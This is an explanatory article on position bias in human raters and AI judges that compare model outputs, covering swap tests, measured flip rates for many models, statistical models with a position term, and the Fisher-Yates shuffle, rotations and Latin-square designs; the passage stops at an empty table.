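# Random presentation order as a defence against position bias in human and AI judging

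## How order enters a comparison of AI outputs

Developers of AI systems often measure quality by having a *judge* compare two or more outputs that answer the same request and decide which is best. Each output is a *candidate*, and the judge is either a person (a human rater) or another AI model (an AI judge). The candidates must appear in some order on the screen or in the prompt, and the verdict sometimes depends on which one comes first. The usual defence is to randomise the order.

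Developers rely on comparisons because they cannot write down a formula for what people want from an answer, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name. Both people and AI models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So developers collect pairs of answers, have a judge mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as the judges would. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative. If a judge prefers an answer because of its position, it therefore enters the training data marked as chosen, just like an answer that won on merit.

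Comparisons are also used to rank finished models. On the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A system that has drafted several answers may also need a judge to pick the one to send. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as simpler than ranking the whole list and often needed in practice.

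Some judges are paid labellers hired by a developer through a data company, and others are ordinary users whose chat application has just shown them two replies. A growing share are AI models, which are cheaper and faster. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, and many teams now use no human comparisons.

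### One comparison, step by step

An example from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues shows where order enters a comparison. Two models answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 wrote answer X, and the smaller Vicuna-13B wrote answer Y.

A program now builds a prompt for the AI judge, which here was GPT-4. The prompt contains instructions, then the user's question, then one answer labelled "Assistant A" and, below it, the other labelled "Assistant B". Someone has to choose, either directly or in the code, whether X or Y goes first. The same choice has to be made for a human rater, who would see the answers in two boxes on a screen.

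The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. A and B refer to positions in the prompt, so the program has to translate them into candidates. "A" means X if X went first and Y if Y went first. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) writes this translation out as an explicit rule for each order. A program that omits it will credit half of its shuffled verdicts to the wrong candidate. The record should also include the order. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns against storing every comparison with the preferred answer relabelled as A, because such a table no longer contains the information needed to estimate the effect of position.

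GPT-4 picked answer X when X was listed first, calling it more detailed. When the order was reversed, it picked Y, saying that Y was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. Each explanation seems plausible on its own. The prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid position biases.

### Position bias and its lookalikes

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears. Favouring the first position is called a primacy preference, and favouring the last is called a recency preference. Several other things can also make verdicts look unstable or lopsided, and their remedies differ.

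An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt because models usually choose their words with some randomness. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 returned the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases in MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran each comparison 50 times with two OpenAI models, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. That figure probably overstates pure randomness, because the study also randomised the order from trial to trial, so position bias may explain some of the differences.

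A judge can give the same verdict every time and still have position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always answers "A" is perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible. They found milder cases among real models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, but each chose "A" at a rate more than ten percentage points away from an even split. Getting the same verdict when rerunning a prompt therefore doesn't show that a judge is free of position bias.

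A preference for a label is hard to separate from a preference for a position, because the answer labelled "A" nearly always comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two in multiple-choice tests. In one run they shuffled the letters, so that "B" could appear anywhere in the list, and in another they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its answer. For GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test, they measured how unevenly the model recognised correct answers under the different letters. This unevenness fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points when they shuffled the letters, but to 1.0 when they removed them. Most of that model's apparent preference for a position was therefore a preference for a letter. In other models, a good deal of bias remained without any letters, so the finding doesn't hold for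 every model.

Moving an answer to a different position also changes its letter, so the move alone cannot show whether a judge favours the position or the letter, a limitation that *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges in its own test. This distinction often doesn't matter for shuffling. If the top answer is always labelled "A", a random order gives each candidate the top position and the letter "A" equally often. But shuffling cannot remove a bias towards a label that stays with one candidate. If a program always calls X "Assistant A", even when X comes second, a judge's preference for that name helps X in either order.

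Position bias is one kind of *order effect*, which is any influence of sequence on a verdict. Some order effects come from outside the single comparison. A human rater who has just read two very bad answers may be generous to the next pair. In a debate between two AI systems, the side that speaks last may have an advantage. Shuffling the candidates within each pair does not change the order of tasks or speakers.

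### The swap test

The simplest way to look for position bias is to judge the same pair twice, once in each order. Ignoring ties, this has four possible results.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Who won | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "first" | "second" | X both times | A preference for X that survives the swap |
| "second" | "first" | Y both times | A preference for Y that survives the swap |
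| "first" | "first" | Whichever came first | Primacy, or chance |
| "second" | "second" | Whichever came second | Recency, or chance |

The pattern in each of the four rows is only suggestive. A judge that strongly favours the first position will still pick X twice if X is far better, so a consistent result shows only that any bias was too weak to decide this pair. An inconsistent result does not prove bias either, because a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have no position bias and would still produce each of the four patterns a quarter of the time.

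Over many pairs, the ambiguity mostly goes away. The share of pairs with the pattern "first, first" minus the share with "second, second" equals the average increase in a candidate's chance of winning when it moves from second place to first. If a judge has no position bias, chance produces both patterns equally often, so the difference is close to zero. A count of inconsistent pairs alone cannot show whether a judge favours one position. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in AI answers, therefore reports both how often a swap changes its judges' verdicts and a fitted term for which version the judge leans towards.

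Repeating the identical prompt gives another check. Shi and colleagues ran sampled comparisons three times each and took the share of runs that agreed with the most frequent answer. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench, which works out at roughly 6 disagreements in every 100 pairs of identical runs. When they swapped the order, the winner changed in about 18 pairs out of 100. The sample for the repeated runs was smaller, but a gap that wide is hard to blame on chance. (How large the bias is across judges is the subject of the next section.)

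Evaluators must decide separately how to score a pair when the verdict changes with the order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues counted an answer as the winner only if it won in both orders, and called every other result a tie.

### A model with a term for position

Counting patterns works for one pair at a time. To combine thousands of verdicts on many candidates, researchers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each candidate a score, written s. If p is the probability that X beats Y, the odds of X winning are p / (1 − p), and the model states that the natural logarithm of those odds equals the difference in scores:

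log-odds that X beats Y = s(X) − s(Y)

Equal scores give log-odds of 0, which is a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 1.4 and 1.0 predict the same verdicts as 101.4 and 101.0. In a ranking of AI models, each model gets one score, and the verdicts come from its answers to many different questions.

Nothing in that equation knows which candidate came first. The repair is to add a number b for the judge when X is first and subtract it when X is second:

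X first: log-odds that X beats Y = s(X) − s(Y) + b

X second: log-odds that X beats Y = s(X) − s(Y) − b

A positive b means a lean towards the first position, and a negative b means a lean towards the second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate b for each AI judge and traces this form to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

Suppose X is slightly better, with a score 0.4 above Y's, and the judge has b = 1. Such a judge would pick the answer shown first 73% of the time if the two were equally good.

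| Situation | Log-odds that X wins | Probability that X wins |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.4 | 60% |
| X shown first | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 80% |
| X shown second | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 35% |

This judge prefers X overall, but X still loses nearly two times in three when it is shown second. If the judge's two verdicts in a swap test are independent, X wins both times in 28% of tests and Y in 13%. The answer shown first wins both times in 52%. The answer shown second wins both times in the remaining 7%, purely by chance, since the bias favours the first position.

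Some AI judges report probabilities instead of just naming a winner. Without position bias, the probability that X wins when shown first and the probability that Y wins when shown first should sum to 100%. Here they are 80% and 65%, which sum to 145%. *Who can we trust?* (2026) treats a sum other than 100% as a sign of position bias, and evens out the two orders before fitting any scores.

Recovering scores from verdicts requires both orders, at least for a single pair. Half the sum of the two log-odds, (1.4 − 0.6) / 2, gives the score difference of 0.4, and half their difference, (1.4 + 0.6) / 2, gives b = 1. If X always came first, an analyst would see only the 1.4. That could mean that X has a small advantage and the judge leans moderately towards the first position, that X has a large advantage and the judge has no lean, or even that Y is better by 0.6 and the judge has b = 2. Zhang and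 colleagues prove that, in general, preference and position bias can be separated by swapping the order but not from one order alone.

A larger set of comparisons can sometimes determine b without showing any pair in both orders. For example, if X appears before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the log-odds that the first candidate wins add up to 3b across the three comparisons, because the candidates' scores cancel. Cai and colleagues generalise this into a test of whether a set of comparisons has enough variety in its orders to determine b.

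The model is a simplification because it gives a judge one fixed b for every pair, whereas Shi and colleagues found that the same judge can favour the first answer on some tasks and the second on others. A fixed b does overturn fewer verdicts as the gap in scores grows, which matches their finding that judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better.

A fair coin can decide whether X or Y goes first, and the Fisher-Yates shuffle, a standard algorithm, can randomise longer lists. Each candidate then has the same chance of the better place. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues judged that random placement "can be effective at a large scale with the correct expectations". But randomising the order does not change b, so a single verdict still comes from either an 80% judge or a 35% judge, depending on how the coin fell.

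## How large position bias is in AI judges and human raters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of position bias in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, which first circulated in 2023. They asked ChatGPT to compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. They could make Vicuna win 66 of the 80 comparisons just by choosing the order of the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also found in 2023 that most of the AI judges they tested favoured the answer shown first.

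Later studies mostly take two measures from the swap test. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, including changes that happen by chance. The net lean is the share of pairs won by the candidate shown first, minus the share won by the candidate shown second. Real biases toward the first candidate on some questions and the second on others cancel out in the net lean.

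### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues applied the swap test to 15 judges and collected more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared 30 models' answers to 80 questions with Vicuna-13B's answers, in both orders, giving 4,800 verdicts per judge. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, the judges always compared the models' work with human work.

"Judging the Judges" reports three measures for each judge. The first is repetition stability, the agreement between identical runs. It was above 0.85 for most judges, so chance explains only a small part of the changes in verdict when the order is swapped. The second, position consistency, is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in both orders. The third, preference fairness, runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for a judge that always picks the second.

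The formula for preference fairness looks more complicated than it is. Let p be the number of pairs that went to whichever answer came first, and r the number that went to whichever came second. Before rescaling, the score is

r × r / (r + p) − p × p / (r + p)

which simplifies to r − p. So apart from the rescaling, it is the net lean with the sign reversed.

| Judge | MT-Bench: same winner | MT-Bench: fairness score | DevBench: same winner | DevBench: fairness score |
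|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 0.23 | 84% | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

Claude 3 Haiku is the extreme case, changing its verdict on 77% of DevBench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Nearly all of those changes favoured the answer shown second. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's changes were split almost evenly between the two positions.

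The direction of the bias also varied. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges scored above zero, meaning they leaned towards the second answer, though some did so only very slightly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had found the opposite with earlier judges. A judge's direction on one benchmark did not predict its direction on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no lean on MT-Bench but clearly leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 leaned towards the first. Prompt length made little difference.

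Longer lists reduced consistency more in weak judges than in strong ones. Shi and colleagues gave four judges three answers at a time, in three orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time, compared with 76% for pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 34% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs. Some drop is expected because three verdicts have more chances to disagree than two. A judge choosing at random would pick the same winner every time for half of all pairs and one in nine lists of three.

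Small models can be less consistent than a judge that picks at random. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a swap test on 1,120 answer pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 44.4% and Llama 3 8B in 76.2%. A judge that chose at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would be inconsistent 66.7% of the time, so randomness cannot account for the Llama figure.

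### How often position decides the choice

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. In each run, one model judged pairs for one kind of item, and a single model had written all the AI descriptions. The judge saw every pair in both orders. For 27 runs, the public files record how often the judge chose the description listed first.

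A judge with no position bias that sees every pair in both orders picks the first text half the time. The actual rates ranged from 10.9%, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries by GPT-4, to 92.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions by Mixtral. At 92.3%, moving a text from second place to first raised its chance of being chosen by about 85 percentage points.

Żatuchin counts an item as decided by position if the judge picked the first text in both orders, or the second text in both. The share of such items ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Some of them are probably due to chance, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same position in both orders half the time. But in 18 of the 27 runs, the AI-written text's win rate differed significantly depending on whether it came first or second.

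Position bias can vary widely between runs of the same model. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice on one day and picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. It also gave many unusable answers on that task.

Position bias can distort a result even when the experimenter uses both orders. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against human ones, position decided 72% of the items. Its descriptions won 83% of the items where it picked the same description in both orders, but only 63% of all verdicts. Each item decided by position gives one win to each side, which pulls the total towards an even split. Across the 27 runs, leaving out these items changed the AI text's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 at most.

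These runs date from January 2025 and used older models as judges, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. They do show how much position bias can vary within a single experimental design.

### One model, different biases

Newer models vary as well. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders, using SummEval, a collection with human ratings. They set the sampling temperature to zero to keep randomness low. The table counts the pairs whose verdict changed with the order. "Other" covers changes such as a win in one order and a tie in the other.

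| Judge | Pairs changed by order | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The main SummEval experiment used 1,000 pairs. If these counts refer to the same set, presentation order changed about nine in ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts.

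Zhang and colleagues also fitted a position term for each judge. Converted into probabilities, with ties left out, their estimates imply that the first of two equally good summaries would win about 45% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24% with GPT-4o-mini and 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that combining judges lets opposing biases cancel, but these three all favoured the second summary, so their average would too.

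Claude Haiku's count of 794 to 1 is lopsided enough to raise the possibility of a programming error. However, a failure to translate "A" and "B" back into candidates cannot explain it, because that mistake would produce false reversals in both directions, depending on which summary was better.

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks much less biased on other tasks. Norman and colleagues found that it changed its verdict on 12.3% of pairs in MT-Bench and 16.4% in JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's bias changed direction between studies. In Yagubyan's experiment, it favoured the answer shown first in the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions, which would be unlikely if it had no position bias (p = 0.024). On the news summaries, it favoured the second answer by 273 to 27. The studies differed in both prompts and tasks, so it is unclear which caused the change.

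A judge can have a small position bias overall but larger biases on individual questions. With Yagubyan's other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, the first answer won the majority on 17 of 29 questions, which is well within the range of chance. But when the questions were taken one at a time, both judges showed a significant position bias on 24 of the 29.

### Images, labels and model size

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, gave AI judges a written request and three or four pictures that image generators had made for it, and asked them to pick the best. Each of the 300 requests related to the culture of one of ten countries, and the judges saw each set of pictures in three orders.

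Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, picked the first picture in 48.8% of its 900 choices, compared with the 27.8% expected if it had no preference for any position. Its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of the requests. When the request was for a Chilean family lunch with children finishing a homemade corn pie, it chose whichever of the three pictures came first, although people had rated them 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1 for how well they matched the request.

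Seo then tested whether the judge was favouring the letter "A" rather than the first position. When the letters were replaced with two-character codes unrelated to the order, the judge still chose the first picture 51.8% of the time. Asking for just a choice, instead of a full ranking, reduced the rate only to 44.8%. In multiple-choice tests by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, most of GPT-3.5's apparent position preference was a preference for a letter.

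The judge mainly favoured the first position, with smaller differences among the others. Seo showed it sets of four pictures in four orders, so that each picture appeared once in each position. The judge chose the first position 52.5% of the time and the other three 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8%.

A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the first picture in 27.3% of its choices, almost exactly the rate for a judge with no preference. To fit this model into memory, Seo had to store its weights at lower precision. The smaller model, compressed in the same way, still picked the first picture 48.2% of the time, so compression does not explain the improvement. The larger model's choice still changed with the order on 43.0% of requests, but these changes did not favour the first position.

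According to human ratings, the smaller judge chose less well when its choice depended on the order of the pictures. On the 121 requests where it chose the same picture in all three orders, its choice scored 0.141 above the average of the available pictures. On the other 179, its choice in the original order scored 0.030 below that average, so picking at random would have been slightly better. The larger judge's choices scored above average even on the requests where they changed with the order.

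### The strongest judges of early 2026

Norman and colleagues ran repeated swap tests on 17 judges in March and April 2026. The flip rates below include those of some of the most capable models at the time.

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
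| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

For the two best judges, swapping the order changed the verdict barely more often than asking the same question again. Their rates of agreement between repeated runs imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave different verdicts in about 2 of every 100 pairs of identical runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 3 or 4. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict on identical runs, so the order caused almost all of its changes of verdict on MT-Bench.

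Recent or expensive models did not always have low flip rates. GPT-5.4 came out after Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but presentation order changed its verdicts about three times as often as theirs on MT-Bench.

Norman and colleagues also report how far each judge's rate of choosing "A" was from 50%, but the flip rates are a safer guide to the size of the bias. For Qwen 3 8B, the distance was 19.2 percentage points. Without ties, a judge that far from 50% would have to change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs, about twice the flip rate in the table. Ties may explain the discrepancy, because a judge that often declares a tie will choose "A" less than half the time even if it has no preference for either position.

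The study switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason at length before answering could do better or worse. It also used a single prompt template, and its newest model dates from March 2026.

### Human raters

The bias in one large set of human comparisons was much smaller. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of AI answers. They could call one answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but they could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three differed widely.

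In the combined ratings, Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to no preference. With roughly 9,000 tasks, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 5.1 percentage points.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have produced more of the answers shown as Response 2, in which case the raters were recognising better answers. Or the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression on them.

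The raters had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and the gap was almost the same. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This fits the first explanation, that better answers were more often in second place, because the raters didn't have to compare answers to score them. But position bias could still have affected the scores, because the raters had both answers in front of them. Random assignment would have spread stronger models evenly over both positions and ruled out the first explanation. Without it, the earlier 5.1-point gap could come from position bias, better answers in second place, or both.

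The researchers call the gap small compared with the 25% to 75% they cite for GPT-4 and Claude from the study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the human figure is a net lean averaged over several people, so a rater who favours the first answer can cancel out one who favours the second. Individual raters could therefore be more biased than the average suggests. Measuring a flip rate for human raters would require showing the same pairs in both orders.

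### Close candidates

Position should matter most when the answers are nearly equal, and the human data fit this. Of the 5.1-point gap, 3.7 points came from comparisons where raters called one answer only slightly better.

Shi and colleagues' similar finding for AI judges follows partly from how they measured the gap in quality. They used the candidate's win rate with the same judge, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. Inconsistent verdicts therefore make candidates look closer in quality than they are. If a judge is inconsistent on 60% of a candidate's pairs, for example, the candidate's win rate must be between 30% and 70%, however good or bad the candidate is.

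Seo's image study avoids this problem by measuring closeness with human ratings, and the relationship there was weaker. Qwen3-VL-4B changed its choice on 62.8% of the requests whose pictures had the most similar ratings and on 53.6% of those with the widest differences. One likely reason is that a weak judge often misses differences that are obvious to people. Position bias depends on how close the candidates seem to the judge, so even a large difference in quality does not protect a comparison from it.

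Position bias varies across judges and tasks, so a fixed correction is risky. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer in Yagubyan's experiment but the second when judging the news summaries, so a correction based on the experiment would have made its verdicts on the summaries worse. Random ordering doesn't require an estimate of which position a judge favours or by how much, but it must give every candidate an equal chance of appearing in each position.

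## What the Fisher-Yates shuffle guarantees

The Fisher-Yates shuffle puts a list into random order and is uniform, meaning that every possible order is equally likely. Three candidates can appear in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and ten can appear in 3,628,800. In general, n candidates have n! possible orders, so each order has probability 1/n!.

The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates published the method in 1938 for use with pencil, paper and a table of random numbers. The user wrote down the numbers from 1 to n, picked one at random, struck it out, copied it onto a new list, and repeated this until none were left. In 1964 Richard Durstenfeld published the version that computers use, *Algorithm 235*. It needs only one list, because it swaps each chosen item into its final place.

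### The algorithm and its proof

The modern version fills the positions from last to first. For position n, it draws a whole number j from 1 to n and swaps the candidates in positions j and n. If j equals n, nothing moves. It then does the same for position n − 1, drawing from 1 to n − 1, and so on down to position 2. Position 1 then holds whichever candidate remains.

Three candidates, starting in the order A B C, need two draws.

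| First draw (1 to 3) | List after first swap | Second draw (1 or 2) | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C B A | 1 | B C A |
| 1 | C B A | 2 | C B A |
| 2 | A C B | 1 | C A B |
| 2 | A C B | 2 | A C B |
| 3 | A B C | 1 | B A C |
| 3 | A B C | 2 | A B C |

Each row has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and each of the six orders appears in exactly one row.

The proof for longer lists works the same way. Haas (2020), in *Correctness Proof for Fisher-Yates Shuffle*, starts with an arbitrary target order and asks how likely the algorithm is to produce it. The first draw puts the right candidate in last place with probability 1/n, because that candidate is in one of n equally likely positions. If that has happened, the next draw fills position n − 1 correctly with probability 1/(n − 1). Multiplying the steps together gives

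1/n × 1/(n − 1) × … × 1/2 = 1/n!

Since the target order was arbitrary, every order has this probability, whatever the starting order. A file that always lists the strongest model first gives that model no advantage after the shuffle, as long as the draws don't depend on the file's contents.

Weisstein's *Fisher-Yates Shuffle* states that the proof requires each draw to be uniform on its range and independent of the others. Uniform draws alone are not enough. Suppose that in the table above the second draw copies the first whenever the first is 1 or 2, and is a coin flip when the first is 3. The second draw is still equally likely to be 1 or 2. But B C A and A C B each have probability 1/3, while C A B and C B A never occur, so candidate C can never come first even though each draw separately passes a test for uniformity.

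### What the machine-checked proof covers

A proof on paper covers the algorithm but not the code written to run it. Zetzsche, Lepoint and colleagues (2025) solved much of this problem in *Verifying the Fisher-Yates Shuffle Algorithm in Dafny*, using a programming language with tools that check mathematical proofs about programs. The Amazon Web Services team wanted a reliable shuffle for replacing sensitive data, such as social security numbers, with random substitutes in the same format.

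They proved that a mathematical version of the shuffle, which takes a list of n items and an endless stream of random bits, produces each order with probability exactly 1/n!. They also proved that the executable program, which swaps items in the computer's memory, returns the same order as the mathematical version when both use the same random bits. Together, these results rule out mistakes such as drawing from the wrong range.

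The proof shows that the shuffle places one item correctly, then treats the rest of the list as a smaller shuffle. Multiplying the probabilities of these two steps is valid only if the number just drawn is independent of the bits still in the stream. Zetzsche and colleagues give the example of a faulty coin function that reads the first bit of the stream but does not remove it. Each flip is fair on its own, but the next function to use the stream reads the same bit, so two flips in a row always agree.

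Zetzsche and colleagues assume an endless stream of fair, independent bits. The stream has to be endless because no fixed number of coin flips can produce a probability of exactly one third. They also assume a function that turns those bits into a uniform draw from any range, though earlier work had shown that such a function can exist. The executable program gets its numbers from an outside generator, which they assume behaves like the mathematical one. If that generator is poor, the proof still holds but does not describe what the program does.

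Eberl's earlier *Theory Fisher_Yates* verifies both the front-to-back and back-to-front versions of the shuffle in the proof assistant Isabelle, but it also assumes that the draws are uniform.

### From a fair order to an average verdict

If the order is uniform and independent of the candidates, each candidate is equally likely to appear in each position. With candidate X fixed in one position, the other n − 1 can be arranged in (n − 1)! ways, so X holds that position with probability (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n.

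Now suppose that a judge gives each candidate a score, made up of the candidate's merit plus a bonus for its position. With merit c and position bonuses b₁ to bₙ, the candidate's expected score after a shuffle is

c + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

The second term is the same for every candidate. If the first of three positions adds 6 points, the second adds nothing and the third subtracts 3, every candidate gains 1 point in expectation. The expected difference between two candidates' scores is therefore their difference in merit.

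A similar argument applies to judges that only name a winner, if the candidates are equally good. Seo's small image judge chose the first of four positions about half the time. If it did so with four equally good pictures, each picture would win 25% of the time after a uniform shuffle, because each would be equally likely to appear in each position.

Real position effects need not be this simple. A judge might favour the first position only when the answers are long, or only when a weak answer comes second. A more general definition makes no assumption about the form of the effect. Let f(order) be the probability that the judge picks X when the candidates appear in a given order. The average over all orders is

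average = (1/n!) × the sum of f(order) over all n! orders

*Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) uses this average to build neural networks whose output does not depend on input order. The judge in the earlier example picked X 80% of the time when X came first and 35% when it came second, so the average is about 58%.

One shuffled verdict is an unbiased estimate of this average. The shuffle selects each order with probability 1/n!, so the expected value of f is the sum of f(order) × 1/n! over all orders, which is the average. If an evaluator records a win for X as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected value of that record is also the average. This holds for any order effect, however irregular.

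"Unbiased" describes the average over many repetitions, whereas a single verdict is either 1 or 0. Murphy and colleagues also point out that an estimate can stop being unbiased when a later step is nonlinear. For example, suppose an evaluator wants to know which candidate the judge favours overall. Given the 58% average, the evaluator would always answer X, but relying on the winner of one shuffled comparison would give Y 42% of the time.

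### When fewer orders are enough

Averaging over every order soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows, but it is often unnecessary. Two candidates have only two orders, so a fair coin flip is equivalent to a Fisher-Yates shuffle, which in this case makes a single draw from the numbers 1 and 2.

For longer lists, evaluators can rotate the candidates, moving the first one to the end each time. Three candidates give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so each candidate appears once in each position. A list of n candidates takes n orders this way instead of n!. *BayesBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models update their beliefs as evidence arrives, uses 5 rotations instead of all 120 possible orders. If each position adds a fixed amount to the probability a model assigns to an outcome, averaging over the rotations removes that effect exactly.

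Whether averaging cancels the position effect exactly depends on the scale on which the effect is additive. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) assumes that position adds a fixed amount to an option's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. It therefore averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which again cancels the position effect exactly. Under that assumption, averaging the probabilities themselves would not generally cancel it.

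An evaluator who wants only one verdict can pick one of the n rotations at random. Each candidate then has probability 1/n of holding each position, just as it would after a full shuffle. But a judge may also be influenced by which of two candidates it reads first, and rotation doesn't balance that. Across the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, A comes before B twice and after it once. If B starts d places after A, then A comes before B in n − d of the n rotations. With ten candidates, A comes before its original right-hand neighbour in nine of the ten rotations.

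Adding the reverse of every rotation makes each pair appear equally often in each order. For three candidates, the reversed lists are CBA, ACB and BAC. Together with the rotations, they make up all six possible orders, so this method uses no fewer orders than the full set. For ten candidates, it uses only 20 of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Effects that rotation cannot detect

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, study an order effect that persists however the list is rotated. In this effect, which they call a precedence cycle, A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. If the ends of the list are joined to make a circle, ABC, BCA and CAB all have the same circular order, and reversing a list reverses that order.

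Suppose a judge gives A a 50% chance of winning when the circle runs from A to B to C, and 30% when it runs in the opposite direction. The average over all six orders is 40%. An evaluator who used only the three rotations of ABC would get 50% every time, and so would overestimate A's chances by ten percentage points and see no sign of a problem.

Shuffling the starting list before rotating it makes the estimate unbiased, because each order shown is then uniformly random. In the example, half of the starting lists would give 50% and half would give 30%, which average to the correct 40%. Any one set of rotations would still be off by ten percentage points.

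The same weakness affects tests of whether a judge is sensitive to order. Yuan and Yuan prove that disagreement among a set of rotations cannot reveal the order effects that remain after averaging over those rotations. In their experiments with multiple-choice questions, rotation failed to detect between 5% and 14% of the variation caused by order, depending on the model. Similarly, Park and Lee (2026) show in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that the share of questions on which a model changes its answer under rotation is a lower bound on the share on which it would change its answer under at least one of all possible orders.

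### Latin squares and Williams designs

A set of rotations is an example of a Latin square, a grid in which every candidate appears once in each row and once in each column. If the rows are the orders and the columns are the positions, any Latin square balances the positions, but it doesn't necessarily balance how often each candidate comes directly before another. In the four rotations of ABCD, A comes directly before B three times, and B never comes directly before A.

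Which options are neighbours can matter when a model reads them all in one prompt, because it can relate them to each other as it reads. The AnyJev report sorts the options by their text before rotating them, so the same set of options always produces the same prompts. That makes the result reproducible, but neighbours in the sorted list remain neighbours in most rotations. Any advantage an option gets from a particular neighbour therefore becomes a constant part of the result.

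When an experiment applies several treatments in succession to the same material, one treatment can affect the result of the next. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to arrange the sequences so that each treatment directly follows every other treatment equally often. For n treatments, this takes n sequences if n is even and 2n if n is odd.

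For four candidates, the first row zigzags through the list in the order A, B, D, C. Each later row replaces each letter in the row above with the next letter of the alphabet, except that D becomes A.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
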